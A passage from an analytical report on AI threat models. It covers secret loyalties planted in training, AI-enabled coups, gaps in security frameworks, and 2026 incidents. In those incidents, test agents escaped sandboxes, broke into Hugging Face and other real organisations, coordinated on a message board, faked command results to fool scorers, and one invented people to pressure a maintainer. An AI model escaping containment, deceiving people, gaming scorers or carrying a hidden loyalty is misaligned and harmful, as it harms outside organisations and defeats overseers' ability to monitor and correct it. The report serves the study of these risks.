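The top-left case is close to an ordinary backdoor. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are broad in at least one of these ways. He argues that a loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if the attacker can train it in as intended, the model can conceal it, and the model has enough ability and access to make a difference.

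He thinks developers can already meet the training condition, or nearly can. In an early experiment, Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026).

Banerjee expects the ability condition to be met first through automated AI research, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. An attacker could also order an AI researcher to do the difficult technical work. The loyalty would have to survive any later training. If someone plants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of training might erase it unless the model actively resists change.

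Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, which can arise without anyone intending it. He gives five reasons. The right-hand column contains an assessment of how well each holds up if the attacker runs the company.

| Advantage for defenders | If the attacker runs the company |
|---|---|
| They can try the attacker's method themselves and learn what traces it leaves | Outsiders would need comparable models and computing power |
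| A person has to give the order, so they can monitor what people ask AI researchers to do | He may be able to exempt himself from monitoring |
| Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same person, so they can check one another | Still works if rival models are good enough |
| Catching an attacker stops him from trying again | Someone must have the power to remove or prosecute him |
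| They can test for loyalty to a short list of people, perhaps 25 at high priority | Still works if outsiders do the testing |

The argument about rival companies is the strongest. If each of three companies independently had a 5% chance of having a compromised model, the chance that all three did would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But a flaw in the training methods they share could affect all three at once. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, leaving no equal to check it.

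He also acknowledges that senior executives can bypass monitoring, and calls his first reason a weak claim. His comparison is probably right for a foreign spy or a rogue engineer. For a chief executive, most of the advantages depend on people outside the company having access to its models and records.

### Would existing institutions stop it?

Courts, legislatures and armies have stopped many attempts to seize power, and might stop one that used AI. Davidson accepted that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but he considered them less secure against executive coups, citing Hungary's gradual loss of checks and balances. His main reply was that institutions depend on people to resist, because even when a court declares an order illegal, somebody has to refuse to carry it out.

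AI wouldn't have to replace the whole army for a plotter to seize power. Davidson suggested that controlling 10% of military AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis, though he meant this as an illustration rather than an estimate. Designers could have the other 90% defend the lawful government instead, but those systems would then have to decide which government was lawful.

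Davidson conceded that the case for a coup by a company is more speculative. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, and several suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer would remove the need for collusion, but neither condition holds today.

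A powerful leader might also remove the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought replies that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms between a company and a government, and that many leaders may be opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. Both replies are reasonable. Forethought also argues that everyone should support safeguards because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less convincing, since the head of the leading AI company has a fairly good idea of who that will be.

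Another objection is that the model is speculative. All three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems available when the report came out in April 2025. Forethought calculated that an AI project in 2030 might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Working five times as many hours as people, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion employees. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which nobody has shown. The report calls the risk "alarmingly high" in its conclusion without giving a probability.

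Part of the model has become less speculative since then. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and inferred from Anthropic's figures that staff review at most about one in a million records of its agents' work. Engineers who see so little are less likely to notice tampering, which weakens one of the checks that keep the company honest. People still make the major decisions, and this evidence doesn't show that anyone is planning a coup.

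### How a coup compares with an AI takeover

An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup can follow almost the same path. They differ mainly in whose goals the AI pursues.

| Stage | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers build AI that outperforms people | The same |
| Goals | The AI wants power for itself | The AI serves a small group |
| Spread | It gains a role in research, government and the army | The same |
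| Seizure | It takes power and keeps it | It takes power and hands it to the group |

Hidden goals could also spread from one generation of AI agents to the next. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents make their successors misaligned too. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive uses the same process to pass on a secret loyalty, but he chooses the goal.

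Many remedies therefore help with both dangers. An audit for hidden goals could find those an AI developed itself or those someone planted in it, and monitoring and tight security make it harder for an agent or an executive to tamper with training. Deploying AI in the military too quickly makes both dangers worse.

Solving alignment, by contrast, would prevent an AI takeover but give someone plotting a coup more reliable AI. Davidson replied that a coup doesn't require alignment to be solved, because a leader might trust AI that only appears loyal. The coup could then succeed, and the AI could later remove the leader.

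Merging AI projects could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI but increase the risk of power concentration. It might slow the race between developers and make it harder for an AI to escape, but it would leave fewer rivals to check whoever ran the merged project.

The timing also differs. Pistillo and colleagues worry most about the point when humans are no longer involved in AI research. For a coup, the most dangerous period may come just before that, when AI has replaced the engineers but the chief executive is still giving orders.

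Whether preventing coups is always worthwhile is disputed. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the post announcing Forethought's report, argued that a human takeover might prevent a much worse AI takeover. Let the harm from an AI takeover be 1 and the harm from a human takeover be c. Suppose that if people prevent a coup, an AI takeover follows with probability q, and otherwise neither happens. Preventing the coup then reduces expected harm only if

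q < c

If a human takeover is a tenth as bad, q must be below 10%. The commenter thought most people who have studied AI risk would put q higher.

Another participant replied that this uses the wrong probability. A plotter would have to trust AI with great power while removing most of the people who could control it. If the AI then handed power back to him, alignment was probably going well, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. That is a good reason to use a lower q, though misaligned AI might also keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful. It is sensible to judge each safeguard separately, because some, such as audits, reduce both risks and involve no trade-off.

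### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar described one way this could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Elections continue, and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, accepting this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few very wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

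Qureshi, who interviewed her, summarised the danger as law, elections, public pressure and strikes formally continuing but losing their effect. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it achieves little if AI can do their jobs. Public pressure works partly because governments depend on taxing people's work. Forethought compares a government funded by AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Elections become less useful if a few people control what voters know, and courts may be too slow to keep up with AI.

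Unlike in passive loss of control, a few people are still in charge here, and others can no longer remove them.

Rich people have always had political influence, but the scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* would concentrate power much further and be harder to reverse. Hadshar pointed out that power is still fairly widely distributed. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

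Power concentration by the person in charge is also much harder to model than a coup, because there is no attack for a monitor to detect and each step may be legal and popular. A threat model could instead track whether the checks on that person's power still work, for example by estimating how much of a country's essential work would stop if its workers went on strike. That would give an early warning, but it wouldn't determine how much concentration is too much.

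### Who should have access to Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could discover and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a small group of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important systems.

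The case for this decision is strong because attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders need time to fix many. A year earlier, Forethought had recommended that developers first give powerful hacking capabilities only to those who secure critical systems. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *AI-enabled power grabs* that sharing them with everyone also has dangers.

The argument against restricting access is that a private company, Anthropic, decided who could defend themselves first. Hospitals and governments without access had to rely on Anthropic's choice of partners, while its own staff kept the capability that others lacked. Restricting access can therefore increase the power of insiders even as it reduces misuse by outsiders.

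Forethought's recommendations partly resolve this conflict by calling for several parties to closely monitor defensive use, because someone who finds a flaw can exploit it as well as repair it. Under this rule, restricting Mythos was justified, but Anthropic shouldn't have been the only one to choose the partners or to check how its own staff used the model. Giving access to auditors, and to legislators from more than one political party, would reduce the concentration of power without giving the model to criminals.

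The danger of a coup through Mythos was probably small. Forethought says military systems are not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking them to enable a coup. Competitors are also likely to develop similar models, which would end Anthropic's exclusive access but also bring the misuse that the restriction was meant to prevent. The precedent matters more, because a company could use the same reasoning to keep a much more powerful model to itself for years.

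### Does anyone treat this as a separate category?

Forethought built its whole model around people in charge, and Kwon and colleagues define secret loyalties separately from other attacks. Security frameworks cover similar threats but don't quite include the person at the top. For example, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) has a heading for abuse of credentials and authority, with examples such as stolen tokens and hijacked accounts, which an owner wouldn't need.

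*AI Integrity* (2026), a framework for defending against backdoors and secret loyalties, comes closer. It profiles states, insiders, misaligned AI and terrorists as attackers. But its insider acts because of ideology, personal grievance or recruitment by a foreign power, has only an individual's access, and faces prosecution if caught. A chief executive seeking power fits this profile poorly, since he can order others to grant him access and may control any investigation.

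Among developers, Anthropic partly addressed this threat in August 2026 by rating deliberately engineered misalignment separately. That rating would cover an AI with a secret loyalty, but not an executive who openly orders obedient agents to help him seize power. In April 2025, Forethought said that the rules governing AI behaviour were not designed to prevent coups, though developers often revise these rules.

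Official definitions of loss of control don't cover a person in charge who uses loyal AI agents to seize power. He can still direct, modify and shut down the agents, so even the EU Code's broad definition doesn't apply. An official code would need a separate heading for this threat and duties that he couldn't waive. Forethought's proposals include protection for whistleblowers and AI that alerts independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

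## Which inputs and lifecycle phases do the frameworks cover?

No framework covers every route by which an agent can go wrong, or every phase of its life from design to retirement. The security frameworks are strongest on the inputs an agent receives once it is running. Anthropic and METR concentrate on agents inside the company that built them. A secret loyalty like the one in the ministry's staff-vetting agents begins in training, which the ministry can't inspect.

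### Two meanings of "input"

Threat modellers use "input" in two senses. The first is anything that reaches the agent and can change what it does. For the web shop's agent, this includes the owner's instructions, the returns policy it looks up, the notes it saved about a customer last week, figures from its stock tool, messages from a supplier's sales agent, and the data the developer trained the model on.

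These channels differ in how long a bad input affects the agent. A malicious email affects the agent while it is working on that email. A false note in memory affects the agent whenever the agent reads it, until somebody deletes the note. Poisoned training data changes the model, so it affects every customer who uses that model, and usually only the developer can fix the problem.

The other meaning is what an analyst needs in order to build the threat model:

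- a system diagram, to see where data and commands travel
- a list of permissions, to see what the agent may do
- capability tests, to see what it is able to do
- evidence of propensity, to judge how likely it is to do harm
- monitoring coverage, to judge how much of its activity anyone would notice
- incident records, to learn what has gone wrong before.

The analyst's evidence can be corrupted, just like the agent's instructions. Huang lists false monitoring records, as well as adversaries who rig benchmarks to make their own agents look good, which would mislead a shop choosing between two products. A careful analyst would therefore ask whether anyone, including the agent, could have altered each piece of evidence.

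### What each framework covers

In the table, a channel counts as untrusted if the framework addresses the consequences of that channel carrying false or harmful content. A phase counts as covered if the framework identifies a danger that arises in that phase or specifies a check there.

| Framework | Channels treated as untrusted | Evidence required | Phases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO (version 1) | Training data, prompts, databases, software components, infrastructure, monitoring data, other agents, human feedback | A breakdown of the system by layer; the likelihood and impact of each threat | Training, evaluation, deployment, update |
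| OWASP's agentic list | Hidden prompts, tools, credentials, components loaded while running, memory, messages from other agents | An inventory of the agent's tools, credentials, memory and connections | Deployment, including changes to memory |
| Apollo's DAP framework | Mainly the agent itself, which might talk users into giving it more access | Its task and environment, affordances and permissions; tests of how failures would spread | Design, internal and external deployment |
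| STPA, as applied by Barrett and colleagues | Feedback to the people in charge, which may be wrong or late | Losses, hazards and a diagram of who controls what | Operation |
| Anthropic's pathways | The agent's own work: research results, code, training data and advice | The record of earlier models, training incentives, tests of goals and of the ability to hide them, monitoring | Training of later models, evaluation, internal deployment, some external deployment |
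| METR's method | The agents a developer uses internally | Internal models with their raw reasoning; private facts about capabilities, use and monitoring | Internal deployment |
| Forethought's coup model | Orders from the person in charge, and training that he controls | Audits of models, data and code; who commands the agents and who has the best capabilities | Training, internal deployment, use by armies and governments |

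Two of the cells on evidence are partly inferred. OWASP's headings imply that a team must know its agent's tools and credentials. Forethought doesn't give a procedure for assessing a particular company, but it recommends audits and divided command as safeguards, so an assessor would need to know whether the company has them.

Huang offers MAESTRO for the whole AI lifecycle, but the table's cell on its phases is narrower because none of the threats he lists arises when a company retires an agent. In the Cloud Security Alliance's paper accompanying version 2, "lifecycle" instead refers to five steps for managing agents: identify, classify, control, monitor and assure. The steps start with an existing agent, so a team could complete all five without considering its training.

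As the columns on channels and evidence show, MAESTRO and OWASP cover many channels but require little evidence about the model's inclinations, while Anthropic and METR require a great deal of such evidence but cover outside channels less thoroughly. They differ because they make different assumptions about the agent. If a model is harmless until someone causes it to do harm, the analyst should study every channel that person could use. A complete list of channels won't help much if the model may already be inclined to do harm.

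### Design and training

A team designing an agent decides what the agent is for, what it can reach and who can stop it. The main danger is that the team gives the agent more access than the task needs, or puts it where one failure will cause others. Apollo's framework covers this phase best because a team can apply it before the agent exists.

Stix and colleagues also recommend checking how a failure could spread through connected systems, whether or not those systems use AI. In the shop, the refund agent might wrongly record 300 coats as returned. The stock agent would then stop ordering coats, and the website would keep selling coats the shop doesn't have. Each agent could pass a review of its own permissions, so the team has to examine the agents together.

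An STPA diagram is also useful at this point, although Barrett and colleagues listed causes only for systems in operation. They leave open whether the method works for AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

The dangers in training are poisoned data, backdoors, misaligned goals and secret loyalties. The best framework for analysing them depends on who is responsible. MAESTRO is strongest on outside attackers and lists both data poisoning and backdoors. Anthropic's pathways are strongest on goals that nobody intended and on agents that pass their goals to a successor. Only the coup model fully covers an executive who orders tampering with the training.

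According to the security company Cycode, OWASP puts poisoned training data in its list for applications built on language models, while its separate agentic list covers what happens once a model starts to act. The division is sensible, but a team that used only the agentic list might never consider how the model learned its behaviour.

### What a deploying company cannot observe

During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more of the responses that score highly. If the scoring slightly favours the wrong behaviour, or someone adds examples that favour one person, the weights will come to reflect that. The resulting goal isn't written anywhere as a readable rule, so an engineer can't look for it the way they could search a shop's ordinary software for a line that pays refunds to the owner's cousin.

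A company that only deploys an agent often doesn't have the model's weights. It sends text to the developer's service and gets back text or a request to use a tool. It can't inspect the training data, the scoring or earlier versions of the model, and it doesn't know what the developer's executives told their staff to do. If it trains the model further on its own data, it can check what it added but not what the model had already learned.

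Testing the finished agent is a weak substitute. Suppose the ministry's agent approves an unqualified applicant only when it reads a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one application in a million. If the ministry tests the agent on 10,000 ordinary applications, it has about a 1% chance of including the phrase. It would need about 2.3 million applications for a 90% chance, and would still have to notice that the approval was wrong.

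A broader loyalty should be easier to find. If the agent marks down the company's critics in every report, the ministry could compare their marks with those of similar candidates, but only if it thinks to do so. An agent that chooses when to help its master could also keep the differences small. A misaligned goal is even harder to find in one respect, because there may be no beneficiary whose name the ministry could test.

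METR had access to the companies' internal models and private information, which gave it far more evidence than an ordinary customer has. It could still conclude only that small rogue deployments were plausible.

Of the six kinds of evidence an analyst needs, the shop can produce a diagram and a list of permissions for its own system. It can also test the agent's abilities on its own tasks, evaluate its monitoring and keep incident records. For propensity, it can observe how the agent behaves in the shop, but it depends on the developer or an outside assessor for nearly all other evidence.

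Developers also have limited information about how others use their models. In its February report, Anthropic said that it knew less about others' use of Claude Opus 4.6 than about its own, although it expected major governments and technology companies to use the model substantially. Anthropic could examine the model's training but not a ministry's hiring decisions, while the ministry could examine its hiring decisions but not the training.

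### Evaluation and internal deployment

Evaluation can make an unsafe agent appear safe. Huang considers how an attacker could cause this by supplying biased test cases or overloading the testing system. Anthropic covers evaluation better for this report's purposes because it also considers whether the model could recognise a test, hide its abilities or reason in ways that the testers can't read. Evaluation can also cause harm directly if the agent reaches real systems, as happened in 2026.

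Anthropic's report also separately assesses two model variants, a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and Claude Gov, which is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test result for one version doesn't automatically apply to another, so customers relying on a published assessment should check that it covers the version they are using.

Internal deployment comes before release. Anthropic first used Opus 4.6 within the company for research, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. An agent in that position could tamper with the controls meant to contain it. METR's method covers this danger best because it considers the company's safeguards together with the agent's abilities and inclinations.

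METR's assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March 2026, and the companies' models and practices may have changed soon afterwards. Anthropic expects to publish its own risk reports every three to six months, which would make them more frequent than METR's assessment but less independent. Neither would necessarily cover an agent deployed the day after a report comes out.

### External deployment, updates and retirement

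Once customers are using an agent, outsiders can reach it, and OWASP's list is the most practical guide to what they might do. It covers most of the channels through which an outsider could subvert a running agent, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues link several of its categories to known cases. For example, they cite Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, as a case of tool misuse. The coup model is a better guide to how a customer might use a working agent to seize power.

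Updates are dangerous because people keep trusting checks that no longer apply. An update might be a new model from the developer, a tool added by the shop, or new notes that gradually fill the agent's memory. MAESTRO is best at finding deliberate tampering with updates. Huang considers planted data that corrupts a model at its next update, as well as agents that keep learning from their interactions, where an attacker can insert a hidden trigger after the shop has finished its tests.

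STPA is better for an update that nobody tampered with. Suppose the developer replaces the model with one that is more generous about late returns. Nothing has broken, but the owner still supervises the agent as if it were the old one, so he may not check late returns. STPA is designed to find this mismatch between the controller's understanding and the agent's behaviour. However, Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully addressed AI systems that modify their own training or design, where the mismatch could grow fastest.

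The seven frameworks give little guidance on retiring an agent. A retired agent may leave behind a working login to a payment system, a store of customer data, or a scheduled task that still runs every night. Other agents may still accept messages sent in its name. OWASP's headings on credentials and forged messages would help a team that applied them to a retired agent, but nothing in the list prompts teams to do so.

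### Singapore's lifecycle as a check

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has written an addendum on AI agents to its general guidelines for securing AI systems. It asks owners to map an agent's workflows, find the points that an attacker could exploit, and apply controls across the development lifecycle. The addendum is meant to be read with the guidelines, whose five stages Alston & Bird's *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, sets out:

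1. Planning and design includes training staff about threats and assessing risks.
2. Development includes securing the supply chain and the development environment.
3. Deployment includes securing the infrastructure, preparing for incidents, and releasing the system after security checks and evaluation.
4. Operations and maintenance includes monitoring inputs and outputs for anomalies, and giving people a way to report flaws.
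5. End of life means disposing securely of training data and models.

The last stage confirms that the seven frameworks omit a real phase, retirement. Singapore's advice would still need extending for an agent, since disposing of the model does not cancel the agent's logins or notify its partners to stop trusting it. Thorough disposal can also destroy evidence. If the shop wipes the agent's memory and logs on its last day, nobody can investigate a fraud discovered a month later.

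Singapore's framework has no separate stage for internal deployment, a gap that matters much more to an AI developer than to a shop. If the main checks come just before release, a developer's agents may already have been writing code and handling training data for some time. Securing the development environment against outsiders also would not protect it from an executive with authorised access.

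NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing sets of security controls organised by use of AI rather than by lifecycle phase. One set covers single agents and another covers systems of several agents. The work treats training data and model weights as components to protect. This approach is convenient for a company that knows what kind of system it has, but it makes a phase such as retirement easier to overlook, because that phase has no component of its own.

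### The gaps that remain

Apart from retirement, the most serious gap concerns authorised instructions, which only the coup model consistently treats as a possible source of harm.

Anthropic's February report comes close to covering this in its separate threat model for automated research. It warns that rapid research under human control could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". But the safeguards it lists for this threat are monitoring research capabilities and assessing the model for dangerous goals, neither of which would reveal a person with dangerous goals using an obedient model. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low", mainly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate such research, so this gap will matter more as models improve.

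The frameworks also give little coverage to the harm that several well-behaved agents can cause together. Huang criticised older frameworks for neglecting agents that collude, or that compete for resources and cause unintended damage, but his own lists for groups of agents are mostly attacks, such as impersonation and message interception. Barrett and colleagues leave systems with multiple agents for later work. If the shop's pricing agent and a rival's both learned that matching each other's price increases was profitable, customers would pay more even though nobody had hijacked either agent or told it to fix prices.

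Finally, no framework in the table follows a danger all the way from training into a customer's system. In the ministry's case, the evidence of tampering would be in the developer's training records and the evidence of harm in the ministry's staff files. An investigator would need both to connect the tampering to the harm, but the man the agents secretly serve controls access to the training records.

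## What do the incidents of 2026 show about the threat models?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive real people. The frameworks have categories for most of what these agents did, but the assumptions behind those categories were wrong, above all the assumption that an agent is less dangerous during testing than in use.

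### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. They ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

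According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training, given a task that depended on files it couldn't reach, tried to break out through an internal store of software packages. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another in the store. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours.

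On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, closed the flaw and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

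Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

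The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials, read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the breach first, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Only on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and 73 days after the first attempt in May, did OpenAI realise that the intruders were probably its own agents. It told the public on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August.

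### Claude in tests that were not sealed off

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the live systems of three organisations across six of these runs. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

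Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it recognised at some point that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used credentials taken from a security company to get further into that company's systems. Early on, its reasoning had noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
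- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. The earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, until Anthropic found it on 24 July. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had detected anything. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

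### AISI's open internet and the Medicare portal

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, according to AISI's August *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. According to Scientific American, AISI's technical report called this the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

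AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the first of these actions, and staff ended every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between success and failure had been narrow.

AISI's rate was about 8% (ten runs in 122), while Anthropic's was about one in 23,500 (six in 141,006). The rates differ mostly because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts and deliberately gave all its agents an open connection.

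A smaller case became public in September. In June, an OpenAI agent had opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. To classify the case, a team would need to know the agent's task and whether it was authorized to open those files. If it was not, the agent was rogue in OWASP's sense, even if it only followed a link that someone had left open. The public learned of the incident at least two months after it happened, a much longer delay than after the Hugging Face attack.

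### Which framework would have caught them?

The table tests the three better-documented cases against the frameworks. The choice of category is a judgement, and hindsight makes it easier.

| Case | Closest category | Phase in which it arose | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OWASP's rogue agents; in STPA, a failure to act when necessary | Training, then evaluation | The sandbox would hold and each agent would work alone |
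| Claude | In STPA, a false process model | Evaluation | The test had no route to the internet |
| AISI | OWASP's rogue agents; in the DAP framework, a permission wider than the task | Evaluation | Agents would use the internet only for what the testers had in mind |

STPA describes OpenAI's failure very closely. The sensors worked on 27 June and 5 July, but staff let a dangerous test continue and later put the agents back into service before it was safe. Both are among the unsafe control actions in Barrett and colleagues' intelligence agency example. Both also stemmed from a false process model. OpenAI acknowledged that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. An STPA diagram might have exposed this beforehand, because it would have had to show who received the warnings and what they knew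 about the agents.

The DAP framework would have helped AISI most, because the task required downloads but not contact with strangers. It would have helped OpenAI less. METR found that agents could post on the main message board using only the permissions they needed to install software, so they could still have posted with minimal permissions. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to give each agent its own store. At Anthropic, a team filling in the checklist would have written "no internet access", because everyone involved believed it. The checklist is reliable only if someone tests whether its entries are true.

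None of the eight pathways in Anthropic's risk reports describes an agent that breaks into an unrelated organisation to do better on a test. This is close to what Mowshowitz had in mind when he asked how the company's safeguards would handle a ninth pathway. The coup model doesn't apply either, since nobody in charge ordered the break-in.

Retirement, the phase the frameworks mostly neglect, mattered in two of the cases. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. At AISI, later agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. So a team that ends a run still has to look for what the agent left behind.

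### Is testing safer than deployment?

All three organisations had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, so containment was the main protection left. A customer's agent would usually have had more safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

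These are the developers' own estimates, and a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs so many agents. If participation fell in proportion, there would still be seven attackers instead of 700, and one agent that finds a way in can share it with the rest. Still, the evidence suggests that testing was the more dangerous phase, at least for these models.

AISI's sandbox did hold, and no agent attacked its internal systems. But the open connection left everyone outside AISI exposed to the agents. A team that follows the web-shop method and lists only its own assets would miss that risk, because the open-source maintainer isn't one of its assets.

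The Hugging Face case also began before any evaluation. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had earned rewards for getting round their environment instead of doing the task as intended, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases of unapproved communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply. METR couldn't check this account because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI.

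### Agents that work together

Most of the threats that MAESTRO lists for groups of agents are attacks by outsiders, but there was no outsider on the message board. The agents divided up the work, asked one another to hold or veto risky actions, and appointed coordinators. METR judged that together they reached several milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task.

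Cooperation should at least give monitors more to notice, and it did. The difficulty lay in the last step of the argument that Anthropic makes for its monitoring, where staff step in once a monitor has caught something. That step deserves a term of its own. If r is the chance that staff respond correctly to an alert, the chance of stopping at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − m × d × r)ⁿ

If monitors cover half the activity and catch 80% of the attempts in that half, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is 99.4%. If staff respond correctly to only a quarter of the alerts, the chance of stopping at least one drops to about 65%. It is even lower if the same misunderstanding spoils every response, as seems to have happened at OpenAI.

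Agents also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own commands. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automated scorer, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. METR also had too much evidence for people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed them.

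### Did the agents want power?

The agents were mostly trying to pass a test. OpenAI's evaluations contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that scorer worked.

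METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR found that the main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60 of them and searching for solutions for about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either way, the effort was pointless, because OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were guarding against. As METR understands it, the agents could have submitted their improper answers and received full marks.

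So an agent can do harm without having power as a goal. The agents did gather power as a means, as the 66 with an interest in infrastructure or credentials show, and many theorists of AI risk would expect this. But an assessor who looked only for ambitious hidden goals could have cleared a model that simply persisted with its task. When METR assessed agents inside four companies that spring, cheating on hard tasks looked like rather weak evidence of a motive for anything worse, but that evidence now looks considerably stronger.

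METR found that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. An early report by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be true of its aim.

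A few agents did observe limits. While a group of agents was breaking into servers, one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed this as social engineering. But a different model at AISI tried to deceive a real person, so a threat model can't rely on agents observing such limits.

### Configuration failure or early loss of control?

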